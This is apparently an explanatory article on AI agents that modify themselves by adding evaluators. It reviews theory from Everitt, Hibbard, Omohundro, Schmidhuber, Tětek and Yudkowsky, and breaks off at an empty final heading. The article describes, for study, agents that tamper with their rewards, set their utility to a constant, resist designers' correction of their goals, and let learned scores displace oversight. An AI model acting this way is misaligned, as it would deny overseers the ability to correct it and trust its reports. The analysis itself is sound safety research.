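# Self-modification that adds new evaluators to an agent

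## What it means for an agent to add an evaluator

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents can also change themselves by editing their own code, retraining the neural networks they run on, or writing new components. AI safety researchers have long worried that such an agent might rewrite its goal. But an agent can also keep the goal its designers wrote and add an evaluator alongside it, such as a component that scores how good a plan looks. The designers had reasons before launch to believe that the agent would behave well, and an unchanged goal does not guarantee that those reasons still hold after the addition.

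### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what has happened so far. A *utility function* gives what has happened so far a number, higher meaning better. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, write both as functions of the history h, the full record of actions and observations. The policy maps h to an action, and the utility function u maps h to a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to make the sum

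u(h1) + γ·u(h2) + γ²·u(h3) + …

as large as it can in expectation. Here h1, h2 and so on are the history at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent prefers utility soon to utility later. The utility function that an agent has at launch is its *original objective*, written u1.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, each observation includes a number called the *reward*, and the utility of a history is the last reward received. A *critic* is a learned estimate of how much future reward a state or action will bring. A chess position that wins the game in five moves earns no reward yet, but a good critic gives it a high value. Often nobody can write the reward down as a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the true reward function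 is unknown, so developers learn a substitute, called a *reward model*, from people's judgements. This learned function supplies the reward an agent trains on or chooses by. Experience can prove a critic wrong because the reward it predicts comes from elsewhere, but an agent can collect plenty of reward from a mistaken reward model without ever finding out about the mistake.

An *evaluator* is any component that scores, ranks or approves states, actions, outputs or proposed changes to the agent. An *added evaluator* is one that the agent builds or acquires after launch.

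### A research agent and its goal

A research agent, for example, might be launched to produce correct results. Its u1 is high when its released results hold up under checking and low otherwise. After some months, it has logged thousands of ideas it tried, and it trains a small network on the log to give each new idea a promise score, which predicts how promising the idea looks.

Adding an evaluator is different from changing the agent's goal, though the two are easy to confuse. The agent would change its goal if it rewrote u1 to count results whether or not they were correct. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its utility function to a constant 1. Every history from then on has maximum utility, and the agent only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function.

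The research agent also has not tampered with the signal that feeds its goal, as it would if it edited the test logs that determine u1's verdicts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two types: interfering with the program that computes the reward, and interfering with the information the program receives about the world. It excludes gaming, where the agent earns unintended reward without touching the reward process, for instance by releasing thousands of correct but trivial results. The line between tampering and changing the goal is not always clear. Rewriting the reward program is tampering if the agent's goal is "whatever this program outputs", but it changes the goal if the goal is the function that the program computes.

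When the agent adds the promise score, u1 stays the same and the logs stay accurate, but the route from observation to action changes. In the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues, this would be a change of policy with the utility function held fixed, though even that depends on how the policy is defined. They do not count ordinary learning algorithms as self-modification, because an algorithm that keeps learning is still one fixed rule from histories to actions. By that standard, an agent launched with a routine for building scores does not modify itself when it runs the routine. The case for its safety at launch would then have to cover every score the routine might build, which is hardly an easier task.

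An intact u1 is also less reassuring than it sounds. The same paper points out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, at least where the agent cannot modify itself. One such function assigns 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have picked. So a new evaluator with enough influence can make the agent behave as if it had a different goal, even though u1 is unchanged in memory.

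### Five levels of authority

Much therefore depends on the evaluator's *authority*, meaning what its output may decide. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, makes the same point about what agents store. The same content can be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once the agent compiles it into a workflow rule. The survey adds that when an update works locally, this is evidence that it is useful but not permission to use it more widely. The survey mostly covers memories, tools and workflows, but the point also applies to evaluators. The promise score, for example, can rise through five levels of authority without any change to its weights.

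At the lowest level, the evaluator only gives the agent information. The agent sees the score next to each idea but still decides by its own estimate of how many correct results the idea will yield, so a bad score is just a bad piece of evidence. The evidence may even be quite good. In *InsightPro* (2026), a study of automated research ideation, the language model GPT-6 Astra rated 72 machine-written ideas, and its ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.59, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. The model fell short of the experts' agreement with each other only on soundness, which is the dimension closest to this agent's objective.

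Suppose the agent has a thousand ideas, can test only twenty, and uses the score to pick them. Ideas with low scores never get tested, so the agent can't find out which of those scores were wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of this sort of filter by having 12 language models, since overtaken by newer ones, judge 1,099 machine-learning proposals before seeing any experimental results. On average, the models passed 74% of the proposals that human reviewers had rated unsound. A stricter prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then recognised only 36.2% of the sound ones. A research agent that filtered its ideas this way would notice its false approvals when the experiments failed, but would never learn of its false rejections.

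An agent can also train on the score by adjusting its idea generator until its ideas score higher. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, though the researchers, not the agent, built the judge. They trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair would get more citations. They then used it as the reward model for a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas to a given paper. The reward model compares every pair of candidate ideas for that paper, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A panel of three other language models preferred the larger trained generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

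Training the generator on the score creates a new danger because it pushes the generator toward whatever the score rewards, including flaws. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge that sees only the final text cannot tell whether anyone checked a claim against the literature, so it can reward an idea whose text hides the prior work. A search guided by the score finds such ideas by accident, but a generator trained on the score learns to write them. Deleting the score later does not undo what the generator learned.

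So far the agent still runs the experiments and releases only what holds up. If the score chooses actions, that check drops out, and the agent releases whichever result scores highest. An action that u1 ranks low can now win outright. (Had the score trained the whole policy and not just the idea generator, the agent would have arrived here by another road.)

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much the check was worth. In the study, 43 researchers each spent about a hundred hours carrying out an idea from either a human expert or an older language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 before execution, but gave the finished projects 4.1. Human ideas scored 4.8 both times. In most cases, scores before execution only weakly predicted scores afterwards. Newer models have not obviously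 closed the gap. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models, several of them small and cheap, with papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. In blinded expert review, the proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in expected success.

At the highest level, the agent uses the score to decide whether to modify itself. For example, it might propose to drop its slow replication step or install a new version of the promise score, and it makes the change if the proposal scores well. An error at this level can remove the machinery that might expose it, which errors at lower levels leave in place, and a biased score can lead the agent to adopt a replacement with the same bias. A Gödel machine, which is a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its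 expected utility, but a promise score provides no such proof. *VeriEvolve* (2026) observes that real agents that build or refine their own evaluators still rely on some outside check. Such a check can serve as an *anchor*, a fixed set of trusted judgements that the agent cannot alter.

### Three kinds of guarantee

An *alignment guarantee* is a theorem, test result or oversight arrangement that supports the claim that the agent will act well under stated conditions. Each kind depends on a premise that may no longer hold once the agent adds an evaluator.

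Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that an agent free to rewrite itself keeps pursuing its goal, provided that it foresees the effects of rewriting and judges the future by its present utility function, u1. An agent that uses a new evaluator's score only as information still meets this second condition. But if the score determines which actions the agent takes, the agent no longer judges the future by u1, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

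To rely on test results later, developers must assume that the system in use is still the one they tested and that it meets similar situations. The promise score can break this assumption as soon as it guides search, because the agent then works on a different selection of ideas than it did in the tests. Chen and colleagues want evaluations that follow an agent through successive updates. They found little evidence in the literature they surveyed of what happens once adaptation resumes after a repair.

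Continuing oversight allows for an agent that changes, but it needs people who can see what the agent is doing and correct it. Yudkowsky (2001) described the steps in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early design study for safe self-improving AI. Events inside the AI produce something the programmers can observe. The programmers use this to form a correct model of the AI, compare its aims with the aims it should have, and make a change that has the effect they predicted. If they watch u1 and know nothing of the promise score, their model is wrong. Their correction may also fail to last. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would regenerate a deleted function "as soon as the AI notices the gap", so long as the function served the AI's goals. A research agent that had found the score useful would presumably train another.

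### Reflective stability

If an agent can rewrite itself, a trait matters in the long run only if it survives the agent's own choices. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. A reflectively stable goal need not be good. An agent that values only paperclips builds only other paperclip maximisers, so its goal is reflectively stable.

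Reflective consistency is weaker than reflective stability. It requires only that an agent would approve a successor like itself, not that it would reject other kinds. The standard example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may also approve a maximiser if it expects the results to clear the threshold, so it is not reflectively stable.

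Suppose the research agent is a satisficer that accepts any design it expects to yield at least ten correct results a year. It would accept a successor in which the promise score decides everything and the expected yield is eleven. Its rule gives it no reason to prefer a successor without the score, even if it expects that one to yield fifteen.

The words "in some regard" matter because an agent can be stable in having u1, so that every successor carries a copy, but unstable in letting u1 decide. Bostrom also leaves this possibility open in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, but he does not extend the argument to subgoals, which change routinely as the agent learns. If the agent treats the promise score as one more means to correct results, this argument gives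 it no reason to hold back.

*Creating Friendly AI* already dealt with goal systems that build new parts. Yudkowsky held that a feature lasts through repeated self-modification only if the AI can justify it under its current goals, and that decisions to modify the goal system need far more scrutiny than any others. He also addressed a frequent objection, that an AI with curiosity as a subgoal might come to find curiosity more interesting than its main goal and replace the main goal with curiosity. Yudkowsky replied that if "interesting" meant some metric by which the AI judged changes to its goals, he did not know where that metric would come from. In the case of the research agent, the metric came from the agent itself, which trained it on its own log to help it find correct results.

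## Why an ideal agent adds only evaluators that serve its present goal

The research agent can build a promise score without having to obey it. A good enough planner would predict how the score would affect its future behaviour, and would adopt it only if the result was no worse as judged by u1. This is an old argument about goals in general, and several researchers have turned it into theorems. The theorems hold for an ideal agent, which always finds the best available action and knows what every change to itself will do.

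### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that speeding up an algorithm improves a system's performance for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals may make it behave badly, by its current goals, for just as long. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and is given the goal of burning them by a malicious arsonist. The agent still loves books when it decides whether to accept the new goal, so it has every reason to refuse.

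Bostrom's argument has the same form, and he adds that keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. A software agent can copy itself or switch bodies, so it may care little whether any particular copy survives. It cares much more about whether the surviving copies still have its goal.

*The Basic AI Drives* discusses changes to goals in general, but a later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives an example close to an added evaluator. Someone tries to change a chess robot's utility function so that the robot also plays checkers. The robot would still value chess, but it resists because it would play less of it. Suppose someone instead offered the robot a component that scores chess positions quickly and well. This would also add a new source of judgements, but it would improve the robot's chess, so by the same reasoning the robot has grounds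 to accept it.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, as in Omohundro's example of an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by overwriting the function. An agent may also delete parts of a bulky utility function that it never expects to use. Bostrom adds agents with a final goal about their own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. (An agent may also gain from a new goal that other agents can see, which the section on commitments covers.) Bostrom also observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even though they don't yet. One of his explanations is that the person already wants to become someone who cares in this way, so the new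 value serves an existing one.

### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of the argument. In his model, a policy looks at the history h and returns a pair: the next action a′, and the policy π′ that the agent will use from then on. An agent that leaves itself alone returns its own policy every time. The value of a policy π after history h is

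v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′)

where ha′ is the history with the new action added. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The ideal agent's policy, π*, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π* never picks any policy but itself. He assumes that γ stays constant, that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that π* switched to another policy after some history. That policy would have to be worth strictly more than π*. Its value is an average over observations, so it must do strictly better than π* after at least one of them. The utility of the history up to that point is the same for both policies, so the advantage must come from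 the pair that the other policy picks next. But π* picks the best pair there is, so no policy can have that advantage.

Informally, π* can already choose any action at any step, so it has nothing to gain by modifying itself. Choosing this way requires a great deal of computation, and Hibbard (2014) restated the proposition in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* with the added assumption that the agent has adequate resources to calculate all these values.

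Hibbard argues that an agent can learn to predict better without violating the proposition, even if it never changes its policy. The agent cannot assess a better prediction model by looking forward, since it would have to use the old model to do so, so it has to look back at its history instead. He treats this learning as part of the agent's definition, not as an action that the agent chooses. Hibbard does not discuss critics here, but they make predictions too. If the agent updates its critic from experience by a rule it had at launch, the updates would seem to count as learning in his sense, which the proposition does not forbid.

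He makes a related point about agents with several utility functions. Dewey had proposed an agent that holds a pool of candidate functions and shifts weight among them as evidence comes in. Hibbard points out that the weighted sum

u′(h) = Σ P(u | h)·u(h)

is itself a function of the history. The agent therefore has a single utility function that never changes, however much the weights move. It follows that a new preference is an addition to the original objective only if the rule for admitting it was not already part of that objective.

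### Modifying the policy and modifying the utility function

Everitt and colleagues built a fuller model, in which every action has two parts. One part affects the world, such as a chess move, and the other can change the agent itself. In *policy modification*, the second part selects the policy that the agent will follow at the next step, while the utility function stays fixed. In *utility modification*, it selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can always stay unchanged by selecting its current policy or utility function.

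The model lets the agent make any modification at any time. This is a deliberate exaggeration of what real agents can do. If an agent with unlimited access to itself makes no harmful changes, the result also covers agents with fewer opportunities. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the u1-utility the agent can really expect to collect, whatever utility function it may have later.

How the agent uses this freedom depends on how it values an action. Let u and π be its utility function and policy before the action, and u′ and π′ those after it. Let h′ be the history after the action and the environment's response, E the average over possible responses, and V(h′, π) the value of following π from h′ onward. The paper compares three ways to value an action a after a history h.

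Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u′(h′) + γ·V(h′, π) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ·V(h′, π) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ·V(h′, π′) ]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with their current utility function. An ignorant agent, unlike a realistic one, expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions even after it has replaced that policy.

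| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act in the future | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids it | Resists modification by others |

### Three chess agents

The chess agent that can set its utility function to a constant 1 shows the difference. Some invented numbers will help. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, while an agent with no interest in chess earns 0.1. If the agent leaves itself alone and plays well, all three formulas give

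0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 6.

A hedonistic agent values the modification at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, so it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem 14. A policy that keeps setting the utility function to 1 has the value 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed. The agent modifies itself even if it correctly foresees how badly it will play afterwards, because by then it will no longer mind. In the worst case, the modified agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility and is hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open which would happen.

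An ignorant agent calculates a value of 6 with or without the modification, because it assumes that its present policy will keep making good moves and scores those moves by u1. More generally, by Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in one self-modification have the same ignorant value. The agent may therefore make the change or not, and it may just as easily make one that wrecks its own circuitry. Designers are likely to build ignorant agents if they assume that actions affect only the outside world.

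A realistic agent expects 0.6 for the move it makes now and 0.1 for each step after that, for a total of 1.5, and it does not change its utility function.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by u1, since they maximise u1. Theorem 16 covers what happens after the agent has changed itself, perhaps many times. If the agent's initial policy, π1, is optimal by the realistic value function for u1, then every policy it later adopts chooses actions worth as much by u1 as those π1 would have chosen in the same situation.

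The proof goes step by step. Suppose that the agent's current policy chooses optimally by u1, and that it is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible reply from the world. The agent could instead make the same move and hand over to π1. Both options bring the same utility at this step, but π1 does strictly better after that reply and at least as well after every other. In the model, the agent gives every reply some probability, so the loss lowers the expected utility of choosing the worse successor. That choice would therefore not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must act optimally after every reply, and the same reasoning applies to its own choice of successor.

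The theorem improves on Hibbard's by dealing with ties. Hibbard's agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, so his proof shows that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. Other optimal policies might make changes that look equally good. According to Theorem 16, even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only changes that are harmless as measured by u1. Everitt and colleagues add that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees every modification as a tie, so it avoids modifying itself only because of the rule against changing without a gain.

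### From policies to evaluators

Everitt and colleagues do not consider added evaluators, so this application of their model is an inference. Suppose the chess agent trains a network to score positions and considers becoming an agent that always plays the move with the highest score. This would change its future choices but not its utility function, so it is a policy modification. A realistic agent would predict which moves the network will favour and what reward they will bring. Under Theorem 16, it makes the change only if the result, measured by u1, is as good as the best alternative.

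The theorem applies even if the score completely controls the agent's moves, as long as the agent used u1 to evaluate the decision to hand over control. It does not apply if the score gained control in another way, such as through a training process that nobody evaluated using u1.

The checkers case fits the model too. Suppose that with the new term in its utility function, the robot would spend half its time on checkers and earn 0.3 per step instead of 0.6. A realistic robot would predict this change in its later behaviour and reject the term. But it could accept a different utility function if the best policy for that function were also a best policy for u1. The theorem guarantees that the agent's behaviour won't get worse by the standard of u1, not that its utility function will stay the same.

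The result is different if the agent judges future outcomes by the new evaluator instead of u1. Suppose the chess agent rates a plan by how high the outcome's position score will be, using whichever version of the score it has by then. This is the hedonistic formula, with the score in place of u′. The agent now prefers a lenient score to an accurate one, and a score that always returns 1 most of all. It can adopt such a score without changing u1, which stays in memory but no longer affects the agent's choices.

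The agent might instead judge the future by the present version of its score and refuse to switch to a more lenient one. It is then a realistic agent whose goal is the score, so Theorem 16 applies with the score in place of u1. The agent protects the score's mistakes as carefully as it would have protected the original objective, so goal preservation helps the designers only if it starts before the handover.

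The theorem identifies evaluators that an ideal agent would refuse, but the model does not explain why an agent would want to add one. An ideal agent already acts optimally, so a new evaluator can at best match its current performance. Real agents build evaluators because they cannot search every continuation of, say, a chess game. Everitt and colleagues suggest allowing modifications that save computing time and leave behaviour essentially unchanged, but their value functions do not take computing time into account.

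### What the theorem needs

The proof holds only if the initial policy is optimal, because a single suboptimal choice can install a successor that no longer judges by u1. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists in their model even when the agent has infinitely many modifications to choose from, but they do not show how an agent could find it.

The agent also has to know what each modification will do. For a position-scoring network, this means knowing which move the network would rank highest in every position that might arise. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption too strong. They say an important next step is to replace it with a general ability to learn the consequences of self-modification.

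Another requirement is *modification independence*, which means that neither u1 nor the agent's beliefs about the world may depend on which modifications it has made. u1 must therefore give two histories with the same moves and replies the same utility, even if the agent rewrote itself in one of them. The theorem shows that a realistic agent doesn't need a u1 that penalizes every self-modification to prevent trouble. Such a penalty would also discourage useful changes, and a rule that exempts only the useful ones may be hard to write.

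For beliefs, modification independence means that the world's responses depend on what the agent does and not on what is inside it. A new evaluator can break this condition. If a new position score makes the chess agent think longer, the agent can lose on time in a game it would otherwise have won with the same moves. An opponent who can read the agent's code may also play differently once the score is added.

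Finally, the theorem holds only *on-policy*, meaning for histories that the agent's own choices lead to. Suppose the chess agent always opens by advancing its king's pawn. It could adopt a position score that is hopeless in every other opening without doing any worse by u1, because it never expects to play those openings. Everitt and colleagues correctly say that this should never affect the agent's actual actions. But developers often test a system by placing it in situations it would not have reached by itself. If they make the first move for the agent, the theorem does not cover what it does next.

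### A bad objective gets the same protection

No step in the proof of Theorem 16 depends on what u1 rewards. In the paper's example, the chess agent is rewarded for making legal moves as well as for winning. If the designers had set the reward for legal moves so high that the agent earned the most by prolonging its games, it would reject an evaluator that led it to win quickly, for the same reason that the well-designed agent rejects the constant 1. Everitt and colleagues admit that keeping an agent's goal intact does little good if the designers chose the wrong goal. They expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct u1, and to rewrite itself to stop learning if its goal is supposed to change as it learns.

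Exploration is another example. An agent that maximises expected utility may try too few new things and get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. Designers can make it take a random action now and then, but this usually lowers its expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the feature. It could presumably also remove an evaluator that rewards exploration, even if the designers added it for good reasons.

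The agent can also satisfy Theorem 16 and still cheat. Because the chess agent's u1 is the reward it receives, it can alter the chess program so that it gets a high reward without winning. Omohundro describes a similar robot whose goal is to raise the number in an internal register that counts its wins, which it can do without winning. He recommends defining utility by what should happen in the world. Hibbard's 2012 paper works out one way to do this, in which the agent computes utility from its learned model of the environment. In two small examples, agents of this kind do not tamper with their own observations, although Hibbard acknowledges that the examples do not prove this for agents in general.

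### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out how an agent could demand proof before every rewrite. His machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, the costs of computing, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The search program looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

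utility if the machine switches at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t.

Once the machine has found a rewrite and a proof that switching to it is better than not switching, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. The proof therefore also shows that waiting is not worth it, provided that the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber calls this result global optimality.

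The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. The huge rewards that a new evaluator would give do not by themselves justify adding it. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine makes any change that it can prove does no harm. This version could admit an evaluator that makes no difference to utility, which the strict version would reject.

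Because the computing resources it uses affect its utility, a Gödel machine, unlike the ideal chess agent, can have a positive reason to add an evaluator. Some of the proofs may be easy, since the machine only has to show that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher with negligible overhead. An evaluator that gives the same results as an old one in half the time would be similar. A learned position score would be much harder to justify, because the machine would need to prove something about how the network's errors affect its games against opponents it has not played.

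The machine could stop requiring proof before it changes itself. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It keeps the component that approves changes only as long as that component is useful according to its current utility function.

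This caution makes the machine ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this because, he argues, humans cannot do much without a proof either. That argument seems too quick, since engineers routinely adopt components because they have performed well in tests. His earlier *success-story algorithm* similarly let a learning system modify itself without proof. It checked from time to time whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this check.

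## What changes when the agent cannot fully check what it builds

An agent that adopts a component because it tested well can be wrong about it. The agent may choose a component slightly worse than the best one available, it may lack proof that the component is sound, and its tests cover a limited number of cases. Researchers have studied these shortcomings separately, and each weakens the ideal agent's guarantee differently.

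### Small errors of choice

Under Theorem 16, an ideal agent, which always picks the best action, makes only harmless changes to itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the rest of the model but gives the agent small imperfections. An *ε-optimizer* chooses slightly badly, and the action it picks at launch is worth up to ε less than the best one. An *ε-misaligned* agent chooses perfectly, but by a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step. An *ε-ignorant* agent also chooses perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to the next observation are off by up to ε. An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

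An agent in this model can collect a total utility of at most 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues calculated how much of the value still available at step t an agent might fail to collect, measured at step t rather than discounted back to launch. The table gives their bounds for the agents with an error of size ε, along with numerical values for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, where the maximum total utility is 100.

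| Agent | Bound on the loss at step t | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at launch, passes 1 near step 460, reaches 100 near step 918 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 at every step |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 at every step |

Only the first bound grows with time, but a constant loss can still be large. In one of the paper's examples, utility is 1 until the first bad observation and 0 from then on. A safe action never leads to a bad observation, while a risky one has a 2% chance of doing so each time. The ignorant agent believes that the chance is 1% for both, so it may take the risky action every time. If it does, it collects a total utility of about 33 out of a possible 100.

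Impatience can be just as harmful. With γ = 0.99, about half of all discounted value lies in the first 69 steps, so the agent may accept a plan that gives high reward for that long and then none. If the correct discount factor was 0.999, the agent can lose about 870 out of a maximum value of 1,000.

### Why only one kind of error compounds

The ε-optimizer's loss can grow over time because its error limit applies to value discounted to launch. A loss of δ at step t reduces that value by only γ^(t−1)·δ. The agent's first choice may lose up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 at step 918 is equivalent to a loss of slightly less than 0.01 at launch.

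Tětek and colleagues show with a simple example that an agent can come close to this limit. Each version of the agent hands over to a new version at the next step. With the numbers above, every version acts perfectly for the first 917 steps, and every version after that earns nothing. Judged from launch, choosing this line of successors falls short of the best choice by less than 0.01. An agent that could not rewrite itself would use the same decision procedure for all its later choices, and each would be within ε of the best. An agent that rewrites itself can replace that procedure with a worse one.

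Because the misaligned agent is a perfect optimizer, its performance does not decline. By Theorem 16, it accepts only successors that do as well as it would, judged by its own slightly wrong utility function, so the gap between that function and the correct one stays the same. The bound has a factor of 2 because the agent can overrate a bad plan by ε per step and underrate a good plan by ε per step. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, the agent may rate both at 0.99 and take the worse one forever, losing 0.02 per step for a total of 2.

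These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an ε-optimizer need not do this badly. They do not estimate how often one would. Their model also lets the agent modify itself without limit and leaves out people who might notice the decline and correct it. But they suspect that more realistic models of imperfect choice would show similar growth over long periods.

Whether the growing loss matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care as little about step 918 as the agent does, they lose at most 0.01. But if they chose the discount factor because planning further ahead takes too much computation, they lose something they wanted. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.9, the bound reaches the maximum value of 10 by step 67.

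The growing bound also limits only the average loss across possible outcomes. At its first step, an ε-optimizer could adopt a successor that fails completely in a situation with a one-in-10,000 chance of arising, since this adds no more than 0.01 to the average loss measured at launch.

### Which error an added evaluator resembles

Tětek and colleagues do not discuss added evaluators, but their agents can be compared to the research agent at different levels of authority for its promise score. When the score only informs the research agent, a wrong score gives it wrong beliefs about which ideas will succeed, much like their ignorant agent. Its loss may be large, but self-modification does not increase it, and the agent's experiments can correct the beliefs.

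An agent that uses a score to guide its search can miss the best ideas and pick a somewhat worse one, which makes it an ε-optimizer. While the score only filters experiments, the agent's way of choosing stays the same, and so does the bound on each error. The growing bound becomes relevant when the agent also uses the score to search for changes to itself. Training on the score is one such change, because the agent replaces its idea generator with one it has not fully evaluated with u1. The new generator then produces the ideas for the next round of training.

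If the agent chooses its actions by following the score perfectly, the score acts as a slightly wrong utility function, and the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) applies. But ε is the largest error over all possible histories, not the average error on a test set. A learned score that is usually within 0.01 of u1 may be off by 0.5 for some history, which makes the bound 100, too large to guarantee anything.

The compounding case applies best when the agent uses the score to approve self-modifications, because each approval selects the procedure that will make later decisions, perhaps including the next version of the score. An agent could avoid the growing loss by keeping the score fixed and using it to choose successors perfectly, but a real agent will do neither exactly. Tětek and colleagues show that the losses from different imperfections add up, and that the total can grow exponentially if the agent's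 choices are even slightly imperfect.

### Löb's theorem

An agent might try to avoid such errors by proving that a new evaluator is sound before relying on it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that a theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to this. They studied *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

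Let T be the theory the agent reasons in (its axioms and rules of proof), and suppose T includes basic arithmetic. Let □P mean "T proves P". An agent that trusts its own reasoning would like to prove □P → P for every statement P, which means that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P only if it can prove P.

To see why, suppose that T proves □P → P. We can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.

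1. If T proved L, it would prove □L → P. It would also prove □L, because it can verify its own proofs, and the two together give P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Combined with step 1, this gives a proof of □L → P.
3. Since □L → P is equivalent to L, T proves L.
4. T can verify that proof, so it proves □L. With step 2, it therefore proves P.

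If P is the false statement 0 = 1, a theory that proves □P → P also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot even prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

### An evaluator as strong as the agent

Suppose the research agent releases a result only after proving in T that the result is correct. It designs a faster checker that also searches for proofs in T. Before the checker can release results without the agent's approval, the agent's rule requires it to prove that every result the checker releases will be correct.

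The agent can read the checker's code, so it knows that the checker releases a result only after finding a proof in T that the result is correct. The agent still has to get from "T proves that this result is correct" to "this result is correct", which is the step □P → P. If the checker will eventually find every proof there is, the agent needs this step for every result the checker might consider, including incorrect ones. By Löb's theorem, if T proved all these implications, it would also prove every one of the results correct, and so would be worthless.

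This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent already acts on proofs in T, but it cannot justify letting another component do the same. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so running on a real computer does not remove the problem. A Gödel machine would presumably face it too if it tried to replace its proof searcher with an equally strong one.

Whether the obstacle arises depends on how much authority the checker has. If the checker attaches a proof to each result and the agent goes through it, the agent has its own proof and doesn't have to trust the checker. It needs the general statement about the checker's reliability only if it wants to accept results without going through their proofs.

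### Ways round the obstacle

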